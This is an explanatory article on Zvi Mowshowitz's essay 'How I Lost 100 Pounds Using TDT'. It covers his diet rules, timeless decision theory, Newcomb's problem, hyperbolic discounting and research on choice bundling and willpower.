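# "How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT": Zvi Mowshowitz's post and decision theory as self-control

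## What the post says and the theory it names

"How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT" is an essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer and former professional card player. It appeared on 14 March 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and decision-making. Mowshowitz describes losing the weight by treating each decision about food as a decision about what he would do every time the same situation came up. He identifies this approach with timeless decision theory (TDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher and the site's best-known writer, had sketched there in 2009. A decision theory is an account of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard test cases for TDT involve superhuman predictors and copies of oneself, so a diet was an unusual application.

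Mowshowitz became known for playing Magic: The Gathering, a fantasy card game in which players build their own decks. According to MTG Wiki's *Zvi Mowshowitz*, he won the game's Pro Tour event in Tokyo in 2001 and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. *A kind of 'Magic'*, a Fortune profile by Hackett and Roberts (2020), adds that he made money at poker, worked for the professional gambling industry in Las Vegas and worked for a time at the trading firm Jane Street. He now writes mainly about artificial intelligence.

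### The garlic knots

Mowshowitz had got into the habit of stopping for garlic knots at a pizza place called Famiglia on his walk home from class. He liked them quite a bit, but he also hated being fat and the way it made him feel. One day, on the way there, he told himself that he wouldn't be so fat if he didn't keep buying these knots every day. He realised this was trivially true, and then wondered whether the knots were worth it.

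The wording of the question matters most. Someone who asks "should I have garlic knots today?" is comparing pleasure now with a little extra weight later, and will usually choose the knots. Mowshowitz instead asked himself whether he would rather have the knots or have, that same day, the body of someone who had never eaten them. Both options are in the present, and both cover the whole habit instead of one afternoon. He didn't know how many pounds were at stake, but the answer was obvious to him. He walked past the shop and never stopped there for a snack again.

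He then extended the method to the rest of his diet. For each meal he decided how much was worth eating and forbade himself ever to eat more. When the food was in front of him and the limit looked less attractive, he reminded himself that he would decide the same way next time, so he was choosing what he would always do in that situation. Such a standing choice is a policy, and a limit that a person sets and keeps without outside enforcement is a personal rule. Mowshowitz also noticed that the rules supported one another. By keeping to a rule today he was deciding to be someone who keeps his rules, which he counted as an extremely valuable asset in its own right.

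### The rules of the diet

Mowshowitz called the regime the "Don't Eat So Goddamn Much, Shut Your Pie Hole" diet. Besides the fixed portions, it had two main rules. He went from three meals a day to two by dropping dinner, and he gave up all snacks except water. This cut his consumption by more than a third. He had skipped meals before and found that missing dinner hurt far less than he had expected, and within a few weeks he stopped getting hungry at night.

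Under his other rule, Mowshowitz weighed himself every day and compared the reading with a baseline. If he was below it, he lowered the baseline and gave himself a chance to cheat a little. If he was too far above it, he cut out any meal that had more calories than his average. As he describes it, he never raised the baseline.

This is more complicated than the flat ban on garlic knots, but it is still a policy. The reading on the scale is part of the situation, so Mowshowitz was deciding what he would do every time he weighed in under the line or well over it. The rules also allowed exceptions, so a treat after a good weigh-in didn't have to count as a lapse.

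Mowshowitz dropped his worst food choices but found further changes to his diet neither necessary nor worthwhile. He tried exercise and saw no measurable effect on his weight, though this is one man's observation and he gives no figures. In his view, exercise makes you better at exercise for as long as you keep doing it. So he put it off until he had lost the weight. Even then, he judged several programmes not worth the trouble before he found a trainer he was happy with, apart from the price.

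The last obstacle was excess skin, which did not go away on its own and made Mowshowitz feel worse as he lost weight. He felt good about how he looked, for the first time in his life, only after surgery to remove it. This complicates the bargain he struck outside the pizza place, when he pictured getting the full benefit at once. Picturing it that way seems to have been more useful as motivation than as a prediction.

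Mowshowitz is frank that the method may not transfer. To a first approximation, he writes, diets that follow this pattern never work, because most people lack the willpower to sustain them or suffer too much to want to. His working hypothesis is that five unusual things helped him:

- He has extraordinarily strong willpower in such areas.
- He already had a strong affinity for setting rules and abiding by them.
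- He fully believed in what he was doing.
- His life at the time let him put up with temporary discomfort from hunger.
- He thought of all the changes as permanent from the beginning.

He thinks people can learn at least some of these, and that LessWrong readers are the likeliest to manage it.

The willpower item fits poorly with the rest of the essay, which presents the method as making good choices automatic. Years later, in *Sleep, Diet, Exercise and GLP-1 Drugs*, Mowshowitz reported that he had kept his diet up for over 20 years and that it still took a substantial portion of his willpower every day. He blamed a very slow metabolism and said he ate nine or ten meals a week. By his account the weight loss lasted, which is rare. All of this is one person's self-report, and the 2011 post doesn't include his starting weight or how long the loss took.

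### The theory came afterwards

Mowshowitz says he had his method for losing weight years before he recognised it in Yudkowsky's theory, TDT, on LessWrong. The dates support this. In *Ask Zvi, Part II*, a column for a Magic site, a reader asks how he lost all that weight, and Mowshowitz answers that he "stopped eating so goddamn much and shut my pie hole." Elsewhere in the column he looks forward to an internship with the game's publisher. MTG Wiki dates that internship from August 2005, so he had lost the weight by that summer at the latest, four years before Yudkowsky published his sketch of the theory.

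Mowshowitz says he had effectively been reasoning as TDT prescribes before he had a name for it, and that the name later helped him formalise the method and explain it to others. The word "using" in the post's title could therefore mislead, and the weight loss can't count as a trial of the theory. Whether TDT accurately describes his reasoning is a separate question, which requires knowing what TDT is.

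### Newcomb's problem

The usual introduction to the theory is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a superintelligent Predictor sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. If the Predictor expected you to take only box B, it put the million inside; otherwise it left box B empty. It has now gone away, and nothing you do can change what is in the boxes. You have watched it play this game a thousand times without a mistake.

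| | The Predictor expected box B only | The Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should judge an act only by what it causes. Someone who follows CDT compares the choices within each column of the table and finds that taking both boxes brings in an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there. The choice can't cause the million to appear or vanish, so they take both boxes and almost always go home with $1,000.

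Evidential decision theory (EDT) says that you should judge an act by how good the news would be that you had done it. Learning that you had taken only box B would be excellent news, because it would mean the million was almost certainly inside. Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Given that you take one box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Given that you take both, you can expect the sure $1,000 plus a 1% chance of the million, or $11,000, so the evidential theorist takes one box.

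Followers of TDT also take one box, but for a different reason. To forecast your choice so well, the Predictor must have worked through reasoning much like yours, perhaps by simulating you. Your deliberation and the Predictor's forecast are two runs of the same calculation. If you conclude that you should take one box, the Predictor will have forecast that, barring error, and box B is full.

A second puzzle separates TDT from EDT. In Yudkowsky's version, a study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before age 50, against 10% of those who don't. A further study finds a gene that leads people both to chew gum and to get abscesses. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die; among everyone else, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Gum therefore protects people in both groups. A standard evidential theorist still refuses it, because wanting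 to chew is evidence of carrying the gene. A causal theorist chews. A follower of TDT also chews, because a gene, unlike a Predictor, does not work out what you are going to decide.

### Two calculators

TDT adds to the older theories an account of how two events can be correlated when neither causes the other. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2009), the sketch that Mowshowitz had read, explains this with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both computing 123 × 456. Suppose you know the full initial physical state of each machine. Under the ordinary rules of causal reasoning, your remaining uncertainty about one display should then be independent of your uncertainty about the other. But if you learn that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you conclude that the Venus calculator does too, even before a signal could pass between the planets, because you were only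 uncertain about the arithmetic and both machines were doing the same calculation.

Yudkowsky's proposal is to put the answer to the sum into the causal diagram as an item of its own, with both displays depending on it. He then does the same for the agent. Your decision is the output of a calculation that you carry out, and other things in the world may depend on that output: a copy of you, a simulation, a good prediction. To compare your options you suppose that the calculation comes out a certain way, trace what follows everywhere it matters, and do the same for each alternative. In symbols, you pick the action *A* with the highest value of

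Σ U(O) × P(O if this calculation yields A),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*, U(O) is how much you value an outcome, and P is its probability. A causal theorist would have "if I physically do A" in the same place. Yudkowsky also boils the theory down to one sentence, which is the version Mowshowitz recommends to beginners. Put loosely, it tells you to choose as if you were settling the result of the calculation you are running, wherever else anything runs it.

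Functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome, has since replaced TDT. According to GreaterWrong's *Timeless Decision Theory*, this is because FDT does not require an agent to take its observations into account before it weighs its options. TDT does, so an agent following it misses what its policy would have gained in situations that it now knows did not arise.

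### Temptation and binding oneself in advance

Mowshowitz credits TDT with helping him on two fronts, and both need a definition. One is hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in which people value a delayed reward at

V = A / (1 + kD),

where *A* is what the reward would be worth right now, *D* is the delay and *k* measures how impatient the person is. The curve is steep at short delays and flat at long ones, so preferences can reverse as a temptation comes near. Take a snack worth 4 and a benefit worth 10 that arrives three days after it, with *k* equal to 1 per day. Five days ahead of the snack, the snack is worth 4/6, or about 0.67, and the benefit 10/9, or about 1.11, so the person plans to abstain. At the counter the snack is worth its full 4 and the benefit only 10/4, or 2.5. The person eats. Mowshowitz says he overcame this by weighing benefits now against costs now, as he had with the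 garlic knots.

The other is precommitment, a step taken in advance to constrain a later choice. The classic case is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz had repeatedly tried and failed to control his eating by precommitment. With the new method, he no longer had to stop and bind himself beforehand each time he wanted to override an instinct, because he had come to think automatically about which rules would be best to follow.

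Here Mowshowitz is close to Yudkowsky's own concerns. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* calls the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best". Binding yourself in advance, as Ulysses did to the mast, has drawbacks, and an agent who would choose well at the moment of choice doesn't need to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise claim that followers of FDT don't need binding precommitments. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper even mentions dieting. He imagines that humans in a world full of chocolate-chip cookies have finally evolved the ability to make resolutions that carry themselves out.

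The parallel is imperfect, though, as Yudkowsky has a causal theorist point out. Ulysses binds himself because he expects his preferences to change. A causal theorist who resolves in advance to take one box does so to influence the Predictor, without expecting any such change. A dieter at a pizza counter is in Ulysses' position, and no one is predicting what the dieter will do.

Mowshowitz calls a related complaint common and justified. TDT helps when someone else's behaviour depends on the same calculation as yours. Thought experiments can include a Predictor or an identical twin, but in everyday life it is hard to see where you would find another TDT agent, or anyone closely enough linked to you for the theory to matter. Mowshowitz answers that, whether or not there is anybody else, "You can be that other agent." The person who walks past the pizza place tomorrow will want the same things,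 face the same counter and reason in the same way as you do today, much as the calculator on Venus does the same sum as the one on Mars.

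## Why judging a whole series changes the choice

If a dieter accepts that tomorrow's self will choose as today's self does, today's choice is effectively between a month of snacks and a month of abstaining. The dieter may prefer the month of abstaining even if a snack looks better on each day taken by itself. Whether they do depends on how they discount delayed rewards.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a person discounts hyperbolically, with *k* equal to 1 per day. A snack is worth 10 to them at the moment of eating. Abstaining is worth 40, but the benefit arrives nine days later. If they judge today's choice alone, the snack is worth its full 10 and abstaining is worth only 40/(1 + 9), or 4, so they eat the snack.

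Now let the same choice come round every day, and let the person decide once for the whole run. Psychologists call this bundling: judging a choice together with the series of similar choices that will follow it. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the usual way to value a bundle, which is to discount each reward back to today and add up the results. Over *n* days that gives

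snack every day: 10/1 + 10/2 + … + 10/n

abstain every day: 40/10 + 40/11 + … + 40/(n + 9).

A second person discounts exponentially, which means a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each day of delay. If a reward keeps about 77.4% of its value from one day to the next, then 40 in nine days is worth 4 today to this person, just as it is to the first.

| Days in the series | Hyperbolic: snack | Hyperbolic: abstain | Exponential: snack | Exponential: abstain |
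|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 29.3 | 28.8 | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| 11 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 41.6 | 16.7 |
| 30 | 39.9 | 57.0 | 44.3 | 17.7 |

The hyperbolic discounter prefers abstaining only once the series reaches eleven days. Seen from today, eating leads by 6 points on the first day and by 5 to 3.6 on the second. The two options tie at 3.3 on the third day. Abstaining leads on every later day, because waiting an extra nine days matters less when the snack itself is days away. But each of those days adds only about one point in favor of abstaining, so it takes several of them to outweigh the first two. Someone who looks just a week ahead will still eat, by 25.9 to 22.1.

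The exponential discounter never switches. Moving a day's choice further into the future shrinks the snack and the benefit by the same proportion, so the snack stays ahead by 2.5 to 1 on every day of the series and therefore in any total. If δ is the share of value left after each day of delay, the totals are 10 × S and 40δ⁹ × S, where S = 1 + δ + … + δⁿ⁻¹. S cancels when the two totals are compared.

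Many economists use a compromise between these curves, in which value falls exponentially but an immediate reward gets an extra boost. Bundling can reverse a preference under this compromise too, since only the first snack in the series gets the boost. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, argues that this works only for people who are already patient about everything that isn't immediate. He imagines ten rewards of 10, arriving ten time units apart, and sets the exponential and hyperbolic curves so that the first reward is worth 1 today. All ten together are worth 1.11 under steep exponential discounting and 3.08 under hyperbolic discounting, because the distant rewards keep more of their value under the hyperbolic curve.

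### Having the result today

Mowshowitz's question outside the pizza place was whether he would rather have the knots or a slimmer body that same day. Unlike bundling, this comparison removes the delay, so *k* has no effect. In the example, abstaining is worth 40 and eating the knots is worth 10, however impatient the person is. The exponential discounter would therefore abstain too, although no amount of bundling could change that person's choice.

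So the question has a stronger effect than bundling, but it represents the dieter's choice less accurately. Someone who starts abstaining today has to wait for the benefit, and a person who minds waiting has a reason to count the delay against abstaining. The exponential discounter in the example consistently prefers the snack, both well in advance and when it is within reach, and asking the question would lead them to abandon that preference.

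A hyperbolic discounter has more reason to trust the answer, because it is close to the one they would give far enough in advance. A hundred days ahead, the snack is worth 10/101 and abstaining 40/110, so abstaining is worth about 3.7 times as much, and the ratio approaches 4 as the delay grows. Asking the question therefore restores the preference they had before the food was near.

Mowshowitz used both devices. He used the question about his body to decide which habits were worth having, and he bundled his choices by telling himself at the table that he was choosing for every such meal.

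### Ainslie's bargaining selves

George Ainslie, who trained as a psychiatrist and designed the first laboratory demonstrations of hyperbolic discounting, based a theory of willpower on bundling long before Mowshowitz wrote his post. He traces its central idea to his 1975 work and developed it in his book *Breakdown of Will* (2001).

*Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure* (Ainslie, 2009) gives two conditions for bundling. First, the discounted values of a series of rewards must roughly add up, as they do in the example. Second, the person's expectation of getting the whole series must depend on the present choice, even though nothing physically binds them. The second condition is harder to meet, because eating today and abstaining from tomorrow onward would look even better than abstaining from today.

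Ainslie answers that a person's successive selves are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the game is played once, each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If they play repeatedly, they can sustain cooperation, because defecting now puts later cooperation at risk. Tonight's self and next week's self both want to be thin, but each would like an exception for itself.

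The analogy needs one change, because next week's self can't retaliate against tonight's. But if tonight's self gives in, next week's self has less reason to believe that the diet will last, and so less reason to go hungry for it. Each choice is therefore a test case for the rest. A piece of chocolate adds no detectable weight, as Ainslie points out, but a dieter who eats it loses the expectation of sticking to the diet.

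In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) retells a thought experiment from the psychologist John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. An angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing this cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary. Refusing seems worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt, so the present cigarette must matter to her as a precedent for later ones.

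The theory also suggests why dieting is so hard. A rule is easier to keep when it has a bright line, a boundary that leaves no room for argument about what counts as a lapse. Drinkers and smokers can use complete abstinence as their bright line, but dieters have to eat something, and can always think of a slightly different diet that permits the next mouthful. Ainslie cites studies in which most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stopped, while only 5% of overweight dieters lost weight for the long term. These were separate studies of different populations, and bright lines are surely not the only reason the results differ. Mowshowitz did give his diet bright lines by banning dinner and snacks, and even his treats depended on a number on the scale.

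By 2021 Ainslie had come to think that "willpower" covers two abilities. Suppression means keeping one's attention off a temptation or reducing its appeal, which takes continuous effort. Resolve means treating the present choice as a test case, and it can become effortless once a person is confident of it. Ainslie cites Dar and colleagues, who found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath feel no urge to smoke that day, though they have strong urges at other times. Resolve becomes tiring again when an exception looks halfway reasonable and the person has to debate whether to allow it.

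This may help explain why Mowshowitz's supposedly automatic method still took willpower. A flat ban on one shop's garlic knots could well become automatic while deciding how much to eat at each meal stays hard. This is a guess, though, and his posts don't draw Ainslie's distinction.

Putting so much weight on each choice has a drawback. After a single lapse, people who have been abstaining often lose control altogether. Researchers call this the abstinence violation effect and have reported it in dieters as well as drinkers. In one experiment that Ainslie cites, alcoholics drank either alcoholic punch or an indistinguishable placebo. They felt cravings when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not they had. In *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013), Ainslie compares the eventual result of repeated lapses to bankruptcy, because the addict has broken so many resolutions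 that no new one is believable enough to be worth keeping.

In studies of adults' choices about money, about half of the participants fit an exponential curve better than a hyperbolic one, and the theory itself implies that bundling shouldn't help them. Ainslie replies that these people presumably began as hyperbolic discounters in childhood and learned techniques to compensate, possibly including bundling itself. This explanation would be hard to refute even if it were false, which counts somewhat against it. His *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort* (2021) also records that some of the 26 commentators thought other models could predict the same behaviour, for instance by treating delay as a kind of risk.

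### Experiments that bundle the rewards

The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello published the first human test in 2001, with 60 students choosing between sums of money and 34 choosing between amounts of pizza. As Ainslie describes the procedure, they first used an auction to find the smallest early reward that each student would take in preference to a larger, later one. Then they offered that pair as the first of five such choices, several days apart, under one of three conditions:

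- In the free condition, students made each of the five choices separately as it came up.
- In the forced condition, the first choice settled all five.
- In the suggested condition, students stayed free to choose each time, but the experimenters told them that the present choice was "the best indication of how you will choose every time."

Many more students took the larger, later reward in the forced condition than in the free one, whether the reward was money or pizza. The suggestion had a smaller effect in the same direction, which was statistically significant for pizza but not for money, according to Stein and Madden.

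The result for forced bundling has held up fairly well. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested it on rats, which chose between a lever that gave sugar water at once and one that gave it after three seconds. The rats were more willing to wait when each press produced three deliveries in a row. Rats don't pick up cultural ideas about willpower, so this suggests that the effect comes from how animals value delayed rewards. The experiment can't show that seeing a choice as a test case has any effect, because the rats had no later choices to predict.

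Stein and Madden ran a larger online study with 252 American adults and hypothetical money. People discount large sums less steeply than small ones, and most earlier bundles had also been larger in total, so size might have explained the earlier results. To rule this out, they held the totals at $500 for the early option and $1,000 for the late one, and split each into one, three or nine instalments. They then adjusted the delay until the participant was indifferent between the two. The typical participant would wait 266 days for the larger sum as a single payment, 443 days for the first of three instalments, and 715 days for the first of nine. These increases were close on average to what the additive formula predicts, though individuals varied widely.

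A follow-up, *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, reported in 2022 that bundling affected 302 smokers more when the delayed outcome was a loss than when it was a gain. That is encouraging for diets, since dieters are often trying to avoid a future harm. A 2019 systematic review, *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, found four bundling experiments, three with positive results. Ainslie concedes that the effects in people, with short series and small rewards, "have not been dramatic".

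The larger difficulty is that the best results come from conditions in which one choice fixes the others, whereas a dieter's choice at one dinner doesn't bind the later ones. Mowshowitz's reminder that he would decide the same way next time is much closer to Kirby and Guastello's suggestion, for which there is less evidence. Hofmeyr and colleagues tested the suggestion again in 2010 with students, half of them smokers, who expected to make four to six choices two weeks apart. The smokers became more patient both when they had to choose for the whole series and when the experimenters only suggested that the choices were linked.

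### When a series makes people less careful

Seeing a choice as one of a series can also backfire. Khan and Dhar, in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?* (2007), offered people a choice between a "vice", which is tempting now, and a "virtue", which is better in the long run. Some participants thought they would choose only once, while others knew they would face the same choice again, usually a week later.

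Knowing about the second choice made people more likely to take the vice. Among 80 students picking a free film, 57.5% chose a lowbrow one when they expected a single choice and 80% when they expected another the following week. The share choosing the vice rose from 53% to 83% with magazines, and from 57% to 83% when the options were a large cookie and plain fat-free yogurt. When people were offered 100 rupees at once or 175 rupees in two weeks, 37% took the 100 rupees if the offer stood alone and 65% if they knew it would be repeated. Most of the groups had only 30 or 40 people, but the effect was in the same direction in every test.

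The likely reason is optimism. When Khan and Dhar asked people to predict which magazine they would want the following week, 67% predicted a highbrow one. In a comparable group that came back and chose, 36% took one. If you expect to have the yogurt next week, you can have the cookie today and feel less guilty about it. Participants who expected another snack choice anticipated less guilt from the cookie than those choosing once (3.2 versus 4.6 on a seven-point scale). Expecting a later choice of films instead of snacks made no significant difference to what participants ate.

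Khan and Dhar then fixed the second snack in advance. Of the people told they would get yogurt the following week, 90% took the cookie on the first occasion, compared with 42.5% of those told they would get a cookie. When people expected a free choice the second time, 70% took the cookie, and when there was no second occasion, 47.5% did.

The yogurt result fits the logic of Monterosso's angel, since certainty of being good later makes restraint now seem unnecessary. The cookie result doesn't fit, because people who were certain to indulge next week should have seen little point in holding back, yet they held back about as often as people making a single choice. However, one cookie next week is much less bad than smoking a pack a day for life, and it leaves today's yogurt worth having.

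These findings and Kirby and Guastello's can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the researchers made different comparisons. Kirby and Guastello's students all knew that more choices were coming, and the groups differed in how firmly the first choice was tied to the rest. Khan and Dhar compared people who expected another free choice with people who expected none. Expecting to choose again makes people laxer as long as they feel free to do better next time, and tying the choices together removes that excuse.

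Khan and Dhar tested this explanation using the earlier study's suggestion that today's choice is the best guide to next week's. Without the suggestion, 47% of people chose the cookie when making a single choice, and 90% did when they expected to choose again. With it, the 90% fell to 53%. The suggestion therefore removed nearly all of the increase, but it didn't make people more restrained than those making a single choice. However, two snacks a week apart are a very short series. In the worked example, it took eleven days for the total to favour abstaining.

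In the rupee experiment, expecting another offer mainly affected participants who scored high on self-control. The share of them who took the quick money rose from 21% to 64% when they knew the offer would return, while most low scorers took it either way. People who can normally resist are the ones who can believe the excuse "I'll be good next time." This is awkward for Mowshowitz, who counts strong willpower among his advantages.

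People also don't seem to readily treat one choice as evidence about the next unless someone prompts them. Ainslie describes a 2019 experiment by Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which 200 adults did long, boring tasks twice, a week apart, and forecast each time how much they would get through. They showed little awareness that their first performance was evidence about their second. Ainslie objects that nobody had asked them to exercise self-control, so they probably didn't regard their forecasts as resolutions they could break.

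## What links today's choice to tomorrow's

The argument for bundling has a gap because it compares only a month of snacks with a month of abstaining. Someone at the counter could also eat today and start abstaining tomorrow, which is the best plan by their own valuation. In the worked example, eating today's snack and abstaining on the other twenty-nine days is worth 63 points today, compared with 57 for abstaining on all thirty.

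### The price of an exception

The 6 points gained from today's snack have to be weighed against whatever the snack puts at risk on later days. From today's perspective, abstaining on all the remaining days of the month is worth about 23 points more than eating on all of them. Over a year, the difference is about 88 points.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the later days all go the same way. Let *p* be the chance that you abstain on them if you abstain today, and *q* the chance that you abstain on them if you eat today. Over a month, abstaining today is the better choice when

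(p − q) × 23 > 6,

which means that *p* has to exceed *q* by more than about 26 percentage points. Over a year, a gap of about 7 points is enough. In an eleven-day series, the shortest for which bundling worked at all, the gap has to be about 92 points.

Only the gap matters. If it is zero, you are like Monterosso's smoker after the angel has spoken, and today's snack does you no harm later. No gap is large enough to make the exponential discounter skip the snack, because that person would rather eat on the later days too.

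The plan of starting tomorrow has an obvious weakness. Gold's *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* describes a smoker who would most like to smoke today and quit from tomorrow. The smoker can't carry out this plan, because tomorrow they will have the same preferences and will want to put off quitting again. But noticing this doesn't give them a reason to quit today, because *p* and *q* may both be low.

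In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White (2020) defends some predictions about one's own future choices. Imperfect people have a responsibility to manage themselves, and that seems to require taking account of how they are likely to go wrong. White accepts that such a prediction can also be a way of dodging responsibility. Putting a probability on a future choice instead of simply making it may seem evasive, as when Professor Procrastinate, mentioned in *Prediction and Decision* (2026), predicts that he won't write a review because he always puts things off.

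A gap of 26 points could arise because today's choice causes the later ones, because it is merely a sign of them, or because the same reasoning produces both.

### Lapses that cause lapses

The causal explanation is the simplest. Eating the garlic knots might strengthen the habit or weaken your faith in your willpower, and either would make tomorrow's restraint less likely. A causal decision theorist can take both effects into account, so a dieter who abstains for these reasons doesn't need TDT.

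The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) built a formal model of the effect on beliefs in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. They found Ainslie "much more elusive" on why misbehaving today should make it more likely tomorrow. Their own explanation is self-reputation. People are unsure how strong their willpower is and don't accurately remember what they felt when they made earlier choices, but they do remember what they did. So they judge their willpower by their record, and after a lapse they have less reason to think further effort will pay off.

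In an invented example, a dieter thinks there is a 50% chance that she is strong-willed. Strong-willed people resist this snack 90% of the time and weak-willed people 40% of the time. If she resists, she should raise her estimate to 69%, and if she eats, she should lower it to 14%. If she will stay on the diet only while she thinks she is probably strong-willed, today's choice determines whether she continues.

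Suppose she starts 95% sure. One lapse lowers her estimate only to 76%, so she carries on with the diet and the snack has done almost no harm. If she starts at 10%, abstaining raises it only to 20%, and she gives up anyway. The causal link is therefore strongest for people who start somewhere in between. In a passage that Bénabou and Tirole quote, Ainslie similarly says that the current choice matters most to someone who has lapsed often enough to be in doubt, but not so often as to have lost hope. In Bénabou and Tirole's own model, which is richer than this sketch, self-control increases with confidence.

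Several of their results bear on Mowshowitz's diet. People restrain themselves more when they are likely to remember their lapses, so keeping a record helps, and Mowshowitz weighed himself every day. A period of outside control can make people less willing to test their willpower later, which may be one reason precommitment is a poor way to build willpower.

The same fear of a bad precedent can make rules too rigid. Bénabou and Tirole's examples include miserliness, workaholism and anorexia, in which people treat even minor decisions as tests of willpower. In their model, this is more likely when confidence is low and excuses are hard to check, but Mowshowitz's weigh-ins made his excuses easy to check.

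Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, illustrates the mechanism with a game for a lecture audience. He goes along the rows and asks each person to say "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating earns everyone in the room a dime, while defecting earns only the speaker a dollar. He stops at an unpredictable point after at least twenty turns. Nobody gets a second turn, so players can't retaliate. Cooperating costs the speaker 90 cents, so it pays only if it leads more than nine later players to cooperate who otherwise wouldn't have. It could, because later players hear the earlier choices. When Ainslie tried the game, though, the players' awareness of the social situation greatly affected their choices.

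It is unclear how large the gap is for real dieters. Ainslie reports asking people who were trying to break a bad habit whether backsliding today would make it harder to resist tomorrow, and they were almost as likely to say no as yes. He thinks those who said no were probably wrong. The abstinence violation effect also suggests that the gap is wide for some people.

### A sign without a cause

A choice can also be evidence about later choices without affecting them. Suppose a stressful week at work makes you likely to eat garlic knots every day. Abstaining on Monday is then evidence that you will abstain on Tuesday. An evidential theorist may count that as a reason to abstain, even though skipping the knots does nothing about the stress.

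The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected to Ainslie that you don't have a reason to make a choice just because it is a sign of what you will do later. In 1984, the psychologists Quattrone and Tversky found people choosing for this kind of reason. They led their subjects to believe that tolerance for very cold water was a sign of a healthy heart, and the subjects then kept their hands in the water for longer, though this couldn't have made their hearts healthier.

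Holton's lecture notes *Strength of Will* (2009) point to a difference between the two cases. People who hold out in cold water to get good news spoil the test, because their endurance is no longer much evidence about their hearts. But someone who refrains from smoking to see themselves as a person who can refrain really is refraining, and the behaviour doesn't have to reveal a hidden condition. Today's success is therefore still evidence about today, though it may be a poor guide to next month.

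Ainslie answers that people are familiar with "a kind of diagnostic thinking that is also causal". He reads Newcomb's problem as a story about temptation. The million stands for everything you can expect from resisting in the long run, the thousand is the pleasure of giving in once, and the Predictor is you. If you know from experience that you always give in, you expect nothing from resisting and have no motive to try, so your prediction helps cause you to give in.

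This is a good answer, but accepting it means accepting Bratman's point. The dieter's reason to abstain is now that the forecast affects later effort, and a causal theorist can accept that reason.

A thought experiment separates the two explanations. Suppose a drug will erase your memory of today's choice, and a single snack leaves no other trace. Your choice can't encourage or dishearten you tomorrow, so the causal reason for abstaining disappears. An evidential theorist or a follower of TDT could still have a reason to abstain.

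### The same calculation on different days

If tomorrow's self runs exactly the same calculation as today's, the two must reach the same result, with or without the drug. Then *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, and abstaining is the better choice in any series of eleven days or more. Making an exception by deciding to "eat today and abstain from tomorrow" also fails, because "today" refers to a new day each time, and a person who reaches that conclusion every day eats every day.

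A rule that names a date, such as New Year's Eve, avoids this problem. But Ainslie observes that a recovering alcoholic's argument for drinking on New Year's Eve works just as well for her birthday, someone else's birthday and Saturdays.

Real days are not identical. Tomorrow you may be tired or upset, and you will remember what you did today. One reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that people sometimes skip junk food because they have been eating it all week. Recent history is one of the inputs to the decision, so the same reasoning can lead to opposite choices on different days.

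The match doesn't have to be perfect, since a gap of 26 points is enough over a month. The whole person doesn't have to stay the same either. The forum post *notes on can you control the past* describes a person's decision algorithm as "a much smaller fragment of you" that runs in many more places than the full person does. Perhaps the step where you weigh the knots against the habit is the same on Monday and Tuesday, even if your mood changes.

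However, it is hard to say which fragment counts. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain how to suppose that a calculation gives a result it doesn't give. Suppose FDT gives different answers to two problems. If you imagine a different answer to the first, can you leave the answer to the second unchanged? A dieter would have to know whether wanting garlic knots when rested and wanting them when exhausted are the same problem. Today's restraint carries over to the bad days if they are, but may not if they aren't.

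A follower of TDT should count only the similarity between choices that comes from shared reasoning, and ignore what comes from a shared cause such as stress, just as they ignore the gene in the chewing-gum case. But a food diary shows only that good days tend to come together, not why. A dieter who estimated *p* and *q* from the diary would probably overestimate the gap between them.

### The argument under the post

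Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether he needed TDT. One thought it was enough to notice that eating too many calories today is part of a strategy of eating too many every day, and then to compare strategies. Another said that CDT and updateless decision theory would both prescribe the same behaviour. Updateless decision theory is a relative of TDT in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best beforehand.

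A third reader credited Mowshowitz's imagination, saying that picturing the result as something he could already have had made it concrete and so offset the tendency to discount an abstract future. The reader had seen the basic comparison in several self-help books, and thought the interesting part was that Mowshowitz had moved it into the past.

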